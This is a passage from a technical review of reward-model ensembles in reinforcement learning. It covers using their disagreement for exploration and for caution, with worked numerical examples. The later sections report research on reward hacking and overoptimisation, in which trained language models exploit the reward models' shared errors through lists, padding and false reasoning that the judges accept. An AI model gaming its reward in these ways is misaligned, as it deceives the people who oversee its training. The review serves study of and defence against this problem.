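| 2 | −2.0 | −3.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Disagreement | 2.04 | 2.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three members give $A$ a 73% chance of winning, yet their raw outputs disagree by 2.04 because of the constants. The constants also make real disagreement harder to detect. An independent disagreement of 0.4 about some answer would raise the total only to $\sqrt{2.04^2 + 0.4^2} = 2.08$. Dividing by a standard deviation would scale both parts by the same factor, and a cap of 1 would give every answer the same uncertainty.

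*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, removes the constants during training. It adds a penalty to each member's loss, which it credits to Eisenstein and colleagues, equal to a weight times the average over all comparisons of

$$\big(\hat r_k(x,y^+) + \hat r_k(x,y^-)\big)^2$$

where $x$ is the question, $y^+$ the preferred answer and $y^-$ the other one. Rewards of 3 and 1 incur a penalty of 16 before weighting, while rewards of 1 and −1 incur none, although both pairs have the same difference. The paper calls this step crucial and often overlooked.

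Subtracting one average per member after training is simpler than adding a penalty on each pair, but it is not always enough. When people compare only answers to the same question, a member can add a different constant to its rewards for each question without changing its loss. Removing these constants after training requires averaging each member's rewards over several answers to each question and subtracting that average, so the penalty is more convenient. The robot clips being compared can come from any part of the floor, so if they have equal length, there is usually only one constant per member to remove.

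Centring matters more when prior networks are added. A reward predictor trained on observed rewards has to cancel its whole prior at familiar inputs, but a reward model trained on comparisons has to cancel only the differences between the prior's values, so the prior's average level can remain however much data there is. Raising $\beta$ then raises the disagreement everywhere, including at answers that people have compared many times. The tanh that Liang and colleagues use limits these constant offsets but doesn't remove them. If three members' outputs centre on −0.5, 0 and 0.5, their standard deviation is still about 0.4 on inputs that they rank identically.

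## Using the signal to explore

An agent can act on an ensemble's disagreement by adding it to the reward as a bonus or by using Thompson sampling, which here means picking one member at random for each episode and acting as if that member were right.

Suppose the robot knows of a dock that always gives a reward of 0.5. Its five reward predictors predict 0.40, −0.30, 0.10, 0.70 and −0.40 for an unvisited corner at the same distance, so their mean is 0.10 and their disagreement is 0.41. With a coefficient of $c = 1$, the corner scores 0.51 and the robot goes there at once. With $c = 0.5$, the corner scores 0.31 and the robot never goes, because the predictions would change only if it visited. Under Thompson sampling, the robot goes whenever it picks the fourth member, about one episode in five. Thompson sampling has no coefficient to tune, but if the fourth member had predicted 0.45, the robot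 would never go.

Thompson sampling also generally takes more computation than a bonus. A bonus gives the agent one reward to maximise, so it needs only one value function. In Thompson sampling, the agent follows one reward predictor for a whole episode. This requires a policy that maximises that predictor's rewards, and so a separate value function for each member of the ensemble. Thompson sampling therefore takes the least computation when actions have no later consequences.

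### Learning what a person wants

RUNE, the system by Liang and colleagues from the previous section, is an early example of the bonus. Its three reward models learn from a simulated teacher's comparisons of robot clips, and the agent maximises their mean prediction plus the shrinking bonus. The models have different starting weights and train on different random batches of the same comparisons, and none of them uses a prior network.

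After each update to the reward models, the program recomputes the mean and standard deviation for every transition in the replay buffer. Otherwise, a transition stored with a disagreement of 0.41 would keep its old bonus even after the models had come to agree.

Liang and colleagues tested the bonus on seven manipulation tasks, each with two limits on the number of comparisons. The final success rate was higher with the bonus in 12 of the 14 cases and equal in the other two. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs for some of these cases.

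| Task | Comparisons | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep into a hole | 10,000 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Sweep into a hole | 5,000 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.90 ± 0.14 |
| Unlock a door | 2,500 | 0.64 ± 0.45 | 0.80 ± 0.40 |
| Close a window | 500 | 0.86 ± 0.28 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Press a button | 10,000 | 0.35 ± 0.31 | 0.51 ± 0.27 |

Four perfect runs and one complete failure give exactly 0.80 ± 0.40, so a single run could account for the difference in the first row. The consistency across tasks is stronger evidence than any one row. Agents also learned faster with this bonus than with three bonuses that ignore the teacher, including one based on disagreement among models that predict the next state. Using five or seven reward models instead of three made little difference on the one task tested.

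Disagreement can also determine which questions to ask. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) studies how to choose pairs of chatbot answers for people to compare. The ensemble has ten small networks that take the final features of a frozen language model, Gemini Nano, as input. A penalty pulls each network towards its own starting weights, as in weight anchoring. For each prompt, the language model writes 100 candidate answers, and the algorithm picks two for a rater to compare. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on human preferences acts as the rater.

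They compared four ways of picking the pair:

- Passive querying takes two answers at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favours answers that a single reward model scores highly.
- Infomax takes the pair for which the members disagree most about which answer would win.
- Double Thompson sampling draws a member and takes its favourite answer, then draws more members until one has a different favourite.

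Infomax can waste questions. Here are invented rewards from two members for four answers, with the win probabilities they imply.

| Member | A | B | C | D | A beats B | C beats D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −4 | −1 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −4 | 0.27 | 0.95 |

The members disagree most about C and D, so infomax queries them, although both members predict lower rewards for them than for A and B. Double Thompson sampling queries A and B, since each has the highest predicted reward under one of the members. It is also unaffected by the arbitrary constants in reward models, because adding a constant to all of a member's rewards does not change which option has the highest reward.

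Double Thompson sampling did best. With about 3,000 comparisons, it reached the quality that passive querying reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind. Boltzmann exploration was the best method without uncertainty estimates, but it needed many more comparisons than double Thompson sampling. The rater was simulated, and the language model was never trained on the feedback. It only supplied candidates, from which the reward model picked the best.

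Dwaracherla and colleagues treat each answer in isolation, so the algorithm never has to give up a good answer now to learn something later. They leave multi-turn conversations, where an answer affects what follows, to future work.

### From an uncertain state to the road that leads there

A robot on a floor does face that problem. Disagreement between reward predictors is local, so the agent needs a value function $B$ to carry the bonus back to earlier states, with $d$ for the disagreement:

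$$B(s,a) \leftarrow c\,d(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} B(s',a')$$

With $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, an unexplored room with a bonus of 0.41 is worth 0.353 at a distance of 15 steps and 0.346 at 17, so a step towards it scores slightly higher than a step away.

*DreamerV3-XP* looks ahead by using a learned model of the environment. Its bonus $r^{\text{int}}$ is the average over imagined steps that the first section described, and Bierling and colleagues combine it with the environment's reward $r^{\text{ext}}$ using a weight $\lambda$:

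$$\lambda\, r^{\text{ext}} + (1-\lambda)\, r^{\text{int}}$$

Averaging dilutes a single uncertain step. If one of 15 imagined steps has a variance of 0.172, the bonus rises by only 0.011.

With a constant $\lambda$, the agent learned slightly faster on the Atari game Krull, and a shrinking or adaptive $\lambda$ helped a little on a task of swinging a ball into a cup. Each result averages two runs, too few to rule out chance. Because the bonus also includes the mean predicted reward, some of the gain could come from looking ahead at rewards rather than exploring uncertain states.

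A value function for bonuses adds up standard deviations, which overstates the uncertainty about a path's total reward when the errors are independent, because then the variances add. On a path through 100 cells, each with an independent uncertainty of 0.05 about its reward, the bonuses add up to 5 if we ignore the discount, but the standard deviation of the total reward is only $\sqrt{100}\times 0.05 = 0.5$. A long path through fairly familiar cells can therefore outscore a short path to a cell with an uncertainty of 0.41. Thompson sampling avoids this because each ensemble member's total for the path includes its own positive and negative errors, which partly cancel. This may partly explain why the 2018 ensemble learned the chain task faster than an agent with a bonus based on exact visit counts.

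### Why independent targets lose the uncertainty

Thompson sampling works over many steps only if each value function trains on its own targets. The two-state example in the first section, in which the uncertainty about $s_2$ did not reach $s_1$, is a case of Lemma 2 by Osband and colleagues. Let $Y$ be the uncertain value of the next state, normal with mean $\mu_Y$ and variance $\sigma_Y^2$. The algorithm represents the current state's value as another normal variable $X$, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and fits it by squared error using independent samples of the two. The expected loss is

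$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X-Y)^2\big] = (\mu-\mu_Y)^2 + \sigma^2 + \sigma_Y^2$$

The algorithm cannot change $\sigma_Y^2$, so the best fit is $\mu = \mu_Y$ and $\sigma = 0$, which has the correct mean but no uncertainty. If $X$ were always equal to $Y$, the loss would be zero and $X$ would have the correct variance.

An ensemble can keep $X$ and $Y$ matched if each member trains on its own estimates. In the two-state example, suppose five value functions give the five values above for $s_2$. If each member trains $s_1$ on its own estimate for $s_2$, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the members disagree by 0.41 at $s_1$ too. If all five train on the ensemble's average, or on a member drawn afresh for every update, they settle on about 0.10 and the disagreement disappears. A value function trained on bonuses avoids this problem because the bonus is already a measurement of the uncertainty, not a random draw from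 it.

Flennerhag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration*, combined a bonus with Thompson sampling. They compute each value function's error on an observed transition,

$$\delta_k = r + \gamma\, Q_k(s',a') - Q_k(s,a)$$

and use the standard deviation of these errors across the ensemble as the bonus. With $\gamma = 0$, this is exactly the disagreement among reward predictors.

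If the bonus is computed from an ensemble of value functions, adding it to the rewards that train them would create a feedback loop, in which uncertainty raises the reward and the higher reward raises the uncertainty. Flennerhag and colleagues avoid this by training a second ensemble on the bonus and picking a member of either ensemble to act in each episode. Reward predictors don't have this problem because they train only on observed rewards.

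On the DeepSea grid, Thompson sampling did well when moves had predictable results and much worse when the results were partly random. The combined method was close to optimal in both versions, but without prior networks even a large bonus did not restore its full performance. Flennerhag and colleagues argue that a value function has to average over futures the agent has not seen, which is harder when moves have random results, while the error on an observed transition does not depend on that average. On seven Atari games that are hard to explore, their method's mean score relative to human players was 30% higher than the baselines'. However, it scored 5,233 on Montezuma's Revenge, where random network distillation has a published score of 10,070.

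Thompson sampling did better than a count bonus on the 2018 chain but worse than a bonus when moves were random, so neither is clearly better. For an ensemble of reward predictors, the bonus is more practical because it needs one extra value function instead of $K$.

### The leaking prior

Adding a prior network $g$ to a value function makes training harder because the trainable part $f$ then learns from the altered reward $r + \gamma\, g(s',a') - g(s,a)$. Reward predictors avoid this problem because their targets don't include a value estimate for the next state.

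If training ran to perfection, the leak would do no harm. Adding up the extra terms along a path, with the usual discount, makes every prior value cancel except the first:

$$\big[\gamma g_1 - g_0\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma g_2 - g_1\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma g_3 - g_2\big] + \dots = -g_0$$

So $f$ should learn the true value minus the prior, as intended. Until then, however, the extra terms are large random numbers mixed with the reward. Their size depends on how fast the prior varies. For the Fourier priors described earlier, with a standard deviation of 1 and neighbouring cells one unit apart, the extra term has a standard deviation of

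$$\sqrt{1 + \gamma^2 - 2\gamma\, e^{-1/(2\ell^2)}}$$

| Length-scale $\ell$ | Standard deviation of the extra term |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.12 |

With a short length-scale, the extra term at every cell is larger than the reward of 1 that the robot gets only at the dock. Diaz-Bone and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained value functions for a simulated cheetah with a fixed policy. Ordinary training overestimated the values, most of all at short length-scales.

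### Separate losses and soft resets

Diaz-Bone and colleagues keep the prior in the value function but stop it from mixing with the reward. In their algorithm, DEVOTE, the value estimate of member $k$ has four parts:

$$Q_k = q + u_k + h_k + g_k$$

Here $g_k$ is the frozen prior and the other three are trainable networks, each with its own loss:

- The task value $q$ learns from the reward alone, with loss $\big(r + \gamma q(s',a') - q(s,a)\big)^2$.
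- The corrector $h_k$ learns to cancel the prior at visited inputs, with loss $\big(h_k + g_k\big)^2$.
- The carrier $u_k$ learns what remains of the prior in later states, with loss $\big(\gamma(h_k + g_k + u_k)(s',a') - u_k(s,a)\big)^2$.

The ordinary loss is the square of a combination of the three errors, so errors of opposite sign can cancel. If $q$ is too high by 0.5 and $u_k$ too low by 0.5 everywhere, their total is correct and the ordinary loss is unaffected, but the separate losses penalise both errors. With sufficiently flexible networks, a solution that minimises the separate losses also minimises the ordinary one, but the converse does not hold.

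The exploring version replaces $h_k + g_k$ in the carrier's target with its absolute value. Otherwise, remainders of 0.5 in one cell and −0.5 in another would cancel, and a path past both would seem to contain almost nothing new. Because absolute values cannot cancel, they also overstate long paths, as described above. They still led to better exploration in the experiments, so overcounting seems to do less harm than cancelling when the aim is to find new states.

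This structure is close to that of an agent with reward predictors and a bonus. The remainder $|h_k + g_k|$ is a local signal, like the predictors' disagreement, and $u_k$ is its value function. The main difference is that the remainder depends only on which inputs the agent has visited, so it cannot reflect noise in the reward, a limitation it shares with random network distillation.

DEVOTE trains two policies. The first maximises $q$. The second, which explores and collects all the data, maximises $q$ (divided by a measure of its range) plus the novelty terms. DEVOTE trains $q$ on the first policy's next actions, because the exploring policy's would distort it, and trains $u_k$ on the exploring policy's next actions.

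Exploration keeps changing what the policy should pursue, because each visit makes a place less novel. Neural networks trained on a moving target can gradually lose their ability to adapt, partly because many of their units become almost inactive. Diaz-Bone and colleagues counter this with soft resets. Every 250,000 steps, they replace the weights of the carrier and the exploring policy with an equal mix of the current weights and new random ones. They don't reset $q$, so the agent keeps what it has learned about the task.

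In a U-shaped maze without rewards, agents with and without resets had both explored the area around the start after 250,000 steps. By 500,000 steps, only the agent with resets had entered the other corridor. Agents with stronger resets covered more of the maze. Inactive units do not explain the whole effect, because moderate resets left almost no inactive units and the agents still explored too little. The bonus from reward predictors also shrinks, so the value function for that bonus may need resets too.

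### How well the remedy explores

The main experiments used three environments with the rewards removed, and measured the share of states each agent reached. The baselines were soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that explores only by keeping its actions somewhat random, and three exploration methods built on it. These were a 2018-style ensemble with ReLU priors and Thompson sampling, random network distillation, and SOMBRL, a model-based method that seeks uncertainty in a learned model of the environment.

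| Method | DeepSea, 50 by 50 | Spiral maze | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018-style ensemble | Little better than SAC | Good | Little better than SAC |
| Random network distillation | Better than SAC | Failed | Better than SAC |
| SOMBRL | Better than SAC | Better than SAC | Better than SAC |
| DEVOTE | Level with the best baseline | Best | Best |

Diaz-Bone and colleagues also removed DEVOTE's components one at a time. Separate losses helped in all three environments. Soft resets mattered most in the spiral maze, where the edge of the explored area keeps moving, and the Fourier prior mattered most for the cheetah.

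In two further tasks, an agent that follows the reward learns a useful skill but can get stuck before finishing. In one, a four-legged robot in a maze earns reward for moving towards a goal behind a wall and has to find the way round. In the other, a robot arm earns reward for lifting a cube but has to discover where to put it. DEVOTE had the highest return on both. Random network distillation was the only baseline to solve the maze, but in the cube task it reached fewer positions than plain SAC.

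The ensemble's poor result on DeepSea is surprising, since Osband and colleagues solved 60-row grids with the same idea. However, their agents had up to 500,000 episodes, whereas 500,000 steps on a 50-row grid is only 10,000 episodes. The prior scale may also have mattered, because a random network's output is small on a grid this large. Diaz-Bone and colleagues tuned the length-scale of their own priors for each environment but kept the other main settings the same for all methods, so the comparison probably favours DEVOTE somewhat. The comparison did not include an ensemble of reward predictors with a bonus.

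### Optimism before the first visit

Wahab and colleagues object that a bonus cannot draw an agent to a state for the first time, and this objection also applies to single actions. Suppose the robot is at a junction where it has tried three of four moves. The replay buffer holds bonuses for those three, but the value of the fourth is whatever the value network happens to output for an action outside its training data. If that output is low, the robot may never try the fourth move. Wahab and colleagues call the missing property "first-visit optimism", meaning a high score for an action the agent has never taken.

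Reward predictors can supply some of it, because they take the action as an input and so can compute a disagreement for a move the robot has not made. The trick is to keep the local signal out of the value network and add it when the agent chooses:

$$U(s,a) \leftarrow \gamma \max_{a'}\big[c\,d(s',a') + U(s',a')\big], \qquad \text{act on } c\,d(s,a) + U(s,a)$$

For actions in the buffer, this has the same solution as the update for $B$, with $B = c\,d + U$. But the disagreement about an untried move now counts in full, both when the robot stands at the junction and in the target for the cell before it. DEVOTE uses its local signal this way. Beyond the first untried move, the agent still depends on $U$'s output for states it has never seen.

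Wahab and colleagues propose a method, Value Bonuses with Ensemble errors (VBE), that goes further. It draws $k$ frozen random value functions $f_1, \dots, f_k$ and invents a reward for each one:

$$r_i = f_i(s,a) - \gamma f_i(s',a')$$

This is the leaking prior with its sign reversed. By the same cancelling sum, the value function for this reward is $f_i$ itself, so the right answer is known in advance. A second network $\hat f_i$ learns it by temporal-difference learning, and the error is the bonus:

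$$b(s,a) = \max_i \big|\hat f_i(s,a) - f_i(s,a)\big|$$

Before training, $\hat f_i$ and $f_i$ are unrelated random functions, so the bonus is likely to be positive for every action, including untried ones. The bonus at a familiar state also stays high while an unfamiliar state follows it, because even if $\hat f_i$ satisfies its training equation exactly at the familiar state, its error there equals $\gamma$ times its expected error at the next state. The agent chooses actions using the task value plus $c\,b(s,a)$ and updates one randomly chosen $\hat f_i$ per step, so the method needs about twice the training computation of a single value network.

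On DeepSea without rewards, VBE used only one random value function and reached every reachable state on all the grids tested within 10,000 episodes, including all 1,275 on the 50-row grid. An ensemble of 20 value functions with priors covered the grids of 30 and 35 rows but not the larger ones. Random network distillation and another bonus method, ACB, largely stopped finding new states early on. A variant of VBE that learned to copy $f_i$ directly, without temporal-difference learning, did better than the bonus methods but worse than the full version, so first-visit optimism helps by itself and carrying the error back to earlier states helps further.

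VBE also learned fastest on four small control tasks with rewards. On six Atari games, with three runs each, it did better than the ensemble with priors and about as well as random network distillation, which did slightly better on Pitfall. No method learned to play Private Eye well.

The bonus methods failed partly because of how Wahab and colleagues trained them. In the main experiments, the value function for the bonuses estimated what the greedy policy, which does not explore, would collect. When they trained it for the exploring policy instead, random network distillation and ACB did better than VBE, which works best with the greedy policy. An agent that adds its reward predictors' disagreement to the reward should therefore train the value function for the bonus on the exploring policy's actions, as DEVOTE does.

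## Using the signal to act cautiously

An agent can also subtract its predictors' disagreement from the reward, so that it avoids situations they have not learned to predict. This matters most when the agent maximises a predicted reward, because it then tends to choose actions whose reward is overestimated. Suppose the robot chooses among 20 moves that are all truly worth 0. The predictor's errors are normally distributed around 0, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for ten familiar moves and 0.4 for ten unfamiliar ones. The largest of ten draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest predicted reward averages about 0.62 among the unfamiliar moves and about 0.08 among the familiar ones. The robot will almost always pick an unfamiliar move whose reward the predictor overestimates.

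*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how language models trained on human judgements can start to give repetitive, overly long or stylistically exaggerated answers that score well with the reward model but badly with people. Researchers call this reward hacking, or overoptimisation when the true reward first rises and then falls during training. One remedy is to penalise answers whose reward estimates are less trustworthy.

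Suppose a robot has five reward predictors. For room A, which the robot has never entered, they predict 1.5, 0.2, 0.9, −0.3 and 1.2. For room B, which it knows well, they predict 0.55, 0.45, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.48.

| Rule | Room A | Room B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.50 | A |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.50 | A |
| Mean plus disagreement | 1.36 | 0.53 | A |
| Mean minus disagreement | 0.04 | 0.47 | B |
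| Average of the two lowest | −0.05 | 0.47 | B |
| Lowest | −0.30 | 0.45 | B |

When the penalty is $c$ times the disagreement, the robot switches from room A to room B at $c = 0.32$. Unlike a bonus, a penalty should not have a low cap, because the cap would remove the protection where the predictions are least reliable. If the program clipped the penalty at 0.1, room A would score 0.60 and the robot would choose it again.

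The robot can also compare the disagreement with a threshold. If the disagreement exceeds 0.3, for example, the robot stops or asks a person what to do instead of entering the room.

### Planning against the worst reward functions

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) study an agent that trains in one environment and then has to act in an unfamiliar one, without receiving any reward there or being told which actions are safe.

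In their first task, the agent sees a picture of a handwritten digit and chooses one of eleven actions. Ten of them name a digit and earn 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh, asking for help, always earns 0.25. The researchers then show the agent pictures of clothing or letters, for which a careful person would ask for help. An agent that trusts a single reward predictor does so for less than 2% of clothing pictures, because it names a digit whenever any one of the ten has a higher predicted reward than asking for help.

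The remedy starts with an ensemble of reward predictors, each with its own starting weights and its own random order of the training data. There are no prior networks and no noisy targets. The method treats each network as one sample from a belief about the reward function and repeats the following steps:

1. Draw $N$ networks from the ensemble.
2. Calculate the current policy's return under each of them, and keep the $k$ networks that give the lowest returns.
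3. Average the rewards from these $k$ networks, and calculate how much more each action would have earned than the policy did. This difference is the action's regret.
4. Add the regrets to a running total for each action, and choose actions in proportion to their positive totals.

With $k = N$ the procedure maximises the average predicted reward. A small $k$ and a large $N$ bring it close to planning for the worst case. The experiments ran 100 rounds with up to 20 networks each, so Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 networks.

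The method looks for reward functions that are bad for the policy as a whole, rather than penalizing each action separately. Suppose one network predicts with certainty that a picture shows a 3, and another that it shows an 8. The lowest predicted reward is 0 for both digits, so a rule that uses the lowest prediction for each action would ask for help and get a reward of 0.25. The method instead chooses a policy that answers 3 half the time and 8 half the time, because its expected reward is 0.5 under either network. If the networks were spread evenly over all ten digits, guessing would have an expected reward of only 0.1, and asking for help would be better.

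With its most cautious setting, 1 of 20, the algorithm asked for help on 89% of clothing pictures and 68% of letters when it built a separate policy for each picture. These rates were 46 and 69 times those of agents that relied on one predictor. Most of the letters it tried to classify resembled digits, such as o, s and i. It asked for help on less than 2% of ordinary digits and correctly classified about 97% or more of them.

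The figures fell to 29% for clothing and 6% for letters when one policy had to be used for all the unfamiliar pictures. The worst network is then the one that is worst on average over thousands of pictures, and averaging partly cancels a network's optimistic and pessimistic errors on different pictures.

The help action looks safe because the networks predict similar rewards for it even on pictures unlike any they were trained on. Its reward in training was constant, and Mohammedalamen and colleagues argue that networks biased towards small weights learn to output that constant for any input. This helps here, but it hurts exploration, where the same behaviour makes a plain ensemble predict zero in every unvisited corner of the robot's floor. Adding prior networks would probably weaken the effect, because each member would learn to cancel its prior only on digits, and the members would then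 disagree about the help action on clothing too.

Agents also found less obvious forms of caution. In a second task with ten actions, numbered 0 to 9, action $a$ earns $a+1$ if $a$ is the right digit and $-(a+2)/9$ if not. A blind guess averages −0.1 for every action, but a wrong 0 loses 0.22 and a wrong 9 loses 1.22. On unfamiliar pictures, the more cautious policies chose lower numbers. In a third task, a signal in the input showed whether help was available. The cautious policies often asked for help when it was available and never when it was not.

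The agent also needed enough data to act cautiously. With 1% of the digits and slightly noisy rewards, lowering $k$ did not make it ask for help, because the networks had not yet learned that the help action always gives about the same reward.

The last task is driving on a small grid. The car earns 1 for each space forward, loses 2 for each space off the road, and loses twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. In training, obstacles appeared only beside the road. When they later appeared on it, the cautious policies drove more slowly and hit fewer of them, at lower speeds, while the other policies nearly always drove at full speed. The cautious policies slowed down only because some networks had generalised the collision penalty from the roadside to the road, which gave the algorithm a bad case to plan against.

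These problems are small. The implementation stores the policy in a table, assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the state, and evaluates every policy exactly. Training 2,000 predictors would also be impractical if they were large networks, although the method doesn't require new networks in every round.

Uncertainty about the reward does not always call for a safe action. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) samples several actions and several reward functions, and trains the policy on the highest reward any of the actions gets under each function. If two functions are equally likely and each rewards a different action, the best policy chooses each action half the time. This suits a search in which one success among several attempts is enough. The method is not cautious, because the maximum ignores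 bad outcomes unless every attempt is bad.

### Penalties on learned rewards

Some of the early evidence on ensembles of reward models came from averaging their predictions. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, trained reward models on comparisons made by a simulated judge, froze them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. In one test, the agent moves around a grid with two rooms and earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original agent seldom visited the outer room, so the comparisons contained little information about it, and a single reward model sometimes predicted very high rewards there. Some of the new agents trained on a single model earned almost no reward. New agents trained on the mean of five reward models all did at least as well as the original agent.

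No penalty was necessary in that test, because averaging five members more than halves their independent errors, and this was enough to bring the false rewards below the real ones. With a larger outer room or a longer search, some false rewards might remain above the real ones even after averaging.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested uncertainty penalties on language models. A reward model with 7 billion weights stood in for the human judge and labelled pairs of answers. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to simulate disagreement between people. They trained five much smaller reward models on these labels, then compared the mean of the five scores, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

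The first experiments sampled up to 12,500 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest score. All three rules improved the final quality, measured by the large model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, however, the mean still overoptimised, unlike the two cautious rules.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it. Removing it also required a KL penalty, which penalises the model for drifting from its initial distribution of answers. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough with an ensemble, but a single reward model required 0.2, which noticeably lowered the quality of the answers.

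More recently, Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, used an ensemble of five value functions instead of reward predictors. The method combines their disagreement $\sigma_m$ with the spread $\sigma_h$ among three simulated human annotators, and divides the mean value $\mu$ by the result:

$$J = \frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)}$$

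where $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. Dividing never turns a positive value negative, but it has the wrong effect on negative ones. With no annotator spread and $\lambda\alpha = 1$, an action with mean −1 and disagreement 1 scores −0.5, and so beats an action that certainly costs 0.6.

In a six-by-six grid, a trap gives an observed reward of 4 but is harmful under the true reward, and the goal gives a reward of 10. The table shows the average number of trap visits.

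| Agent | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Single value function | 16.2 |
| Ensemble, without discounting | 14.8 |
| Ensemble disagreement only, with discounting | 4 |
| Annotator spread only, with discounting | 9 |
| Both signals, with discounting | 0 |

Measuring uncertainty helped little until the agent acted on it. But the combined result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researcher programmed one annotator to give highly variable rewards at the traps. This makes the annotator signal mark the traps directly, and real annotators might not behave this way. The reported gap between observed and true return is also hard to interpret, because Singha gives it as 3.2 but the average returns, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1.

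Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a small network instead of an ensemble. They train it to copy the internal features of a frozen reward model on a language model's typical answers, and subtract the copying error from the reward. This is random network distillation, except that the error is subtracted rather than added and the target network is trained rather than random. They trained the copying network only on answers to school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The table gives the percentage of correct answers when each rule was used to choose from 512 candidates.

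| Test | Reward model | Reward model minus copying error | Lowest copying error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

With fewer candidates, the reward model alone had reached 79.3% on the first test and 17.3% on the third, so the extra candidates made its results worse. On the two tests outside the copying network's training data, ignoring the reward model altogether and choosing the most typical answer worked better. A penalty that improves results can therefore be a sign that the reward model is of little use.

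A random network worked less well as the target than the reward model's features did. At the best weighting, it gave 74.9% on GSM8K with 512 candidates, against 81.0% for the features. The features probably ignore much of the irrelevant variation between answers that a random network responds to.

### When every member is wrong in the same way

A penalty on disagreement does nothing if the ensemble members agree on a reward that is too high. Suppose five reward models each give an answer a score of 2. Its true quality could be 2 or −1. The scores are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only the scores can tell them apart. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this in general.

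They also calculate how much harm a shared error does. It cancels from the disagreement, as the section on ensemble size explained, but it stays in the mean. If $c$ is the shared part of each member's error and $u$ the independent part, the variance of the error in the mean of $J$ members is

$$\operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}$$

If the shared part accounts for 0.75 of a total variance of 1, this is 0.80 for five members.

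If errors in the scores are normally distributed with variance $v$, the score of the highest-scoring of $K$ candidate answers exceeds that answer's true quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ on average, apart from any constant offset. For 32 candidates, this limit is 2.35 with five ensemble members and 2.28 with 500, a reduction of 3%.

Real judges share much of their error. Afrin and Shihab tested up to four reward models and found that four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low, because they measured errors against another model instead of the truth, and noise in that model looks the same as an error that all the judges share. In another test, five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Their mean score selected a correct answer for 12 problems, and the mean with an uncertainty penalty did so for 13. The model that wrote the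 answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the test could not have detected a modest benefit.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models from scratch, each with a different random seed, and fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model. They could then compare ensembles of five reward models that differed in pretraining with ensembles of five that differed only in fine-tuning. The tasks were summarising online posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that agree with their source.

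The reward models were about equally accurate on data similar to their training data, but their scores diverged on the answers that optimisation produced. When two models with different pretraining each picked the best of the same 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. The table gives the share of prompts on which the chosen summary of an online post beat a summary from the model before optimisation.

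| Reward | Share of wins |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pretraining | 90% |

These figures are for the mean of the members. Subtracting the standard deviation made little difference, with a slight advantage for smaller models on this task.

The researchers then looked for behaviors that reinforcement learning had exaggerated, and found five that the ensembles did not prevent. The share of assistant answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the training comparisons to roughly 50%. Summaries of posts doubled in length and copied about twice as much text from the original. When models were trained to write summaries that agreed with their source, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Agents trained on individual ensemble members showed the same behaviors, so there was almost no disagreement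 to penalize.

Later work reached similar conclusions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a panel of language models judged solutions to mathematics problems. The reward was smoother than with one judge, but in long training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, because the model had found patterns of false reasoning that most of the judges accepted. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the trained model approaches the one that is best for the members' average reward, which includes any bias they share.

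Eisenstein and colleagues drew more negative conclusions than Coste and colleagues, who nearly eliminated the problem even though their ensemble members shared pretraining. The labels may explain part of the difference. Random labeling errors partly cancel out while each reward model trains, but people's mistakes can be systematic, and every member then learns them. Coste and colleagues also used a reward model for the final evaluation, and it may have shared some of the members' preferences.

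Ensemble members can share an error for two reasons, which need different remedies. First, the data may be wrong, for example because raters prefer confident answers to correct ones. More varied networks would all learn the same mistake, and only outside evidence, such as a program that checks the answer, can expose it. Second, the members may extrapolate in the same way to answers far from the data. The error with lists looks like the second kind, since lists were equally common among the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data.

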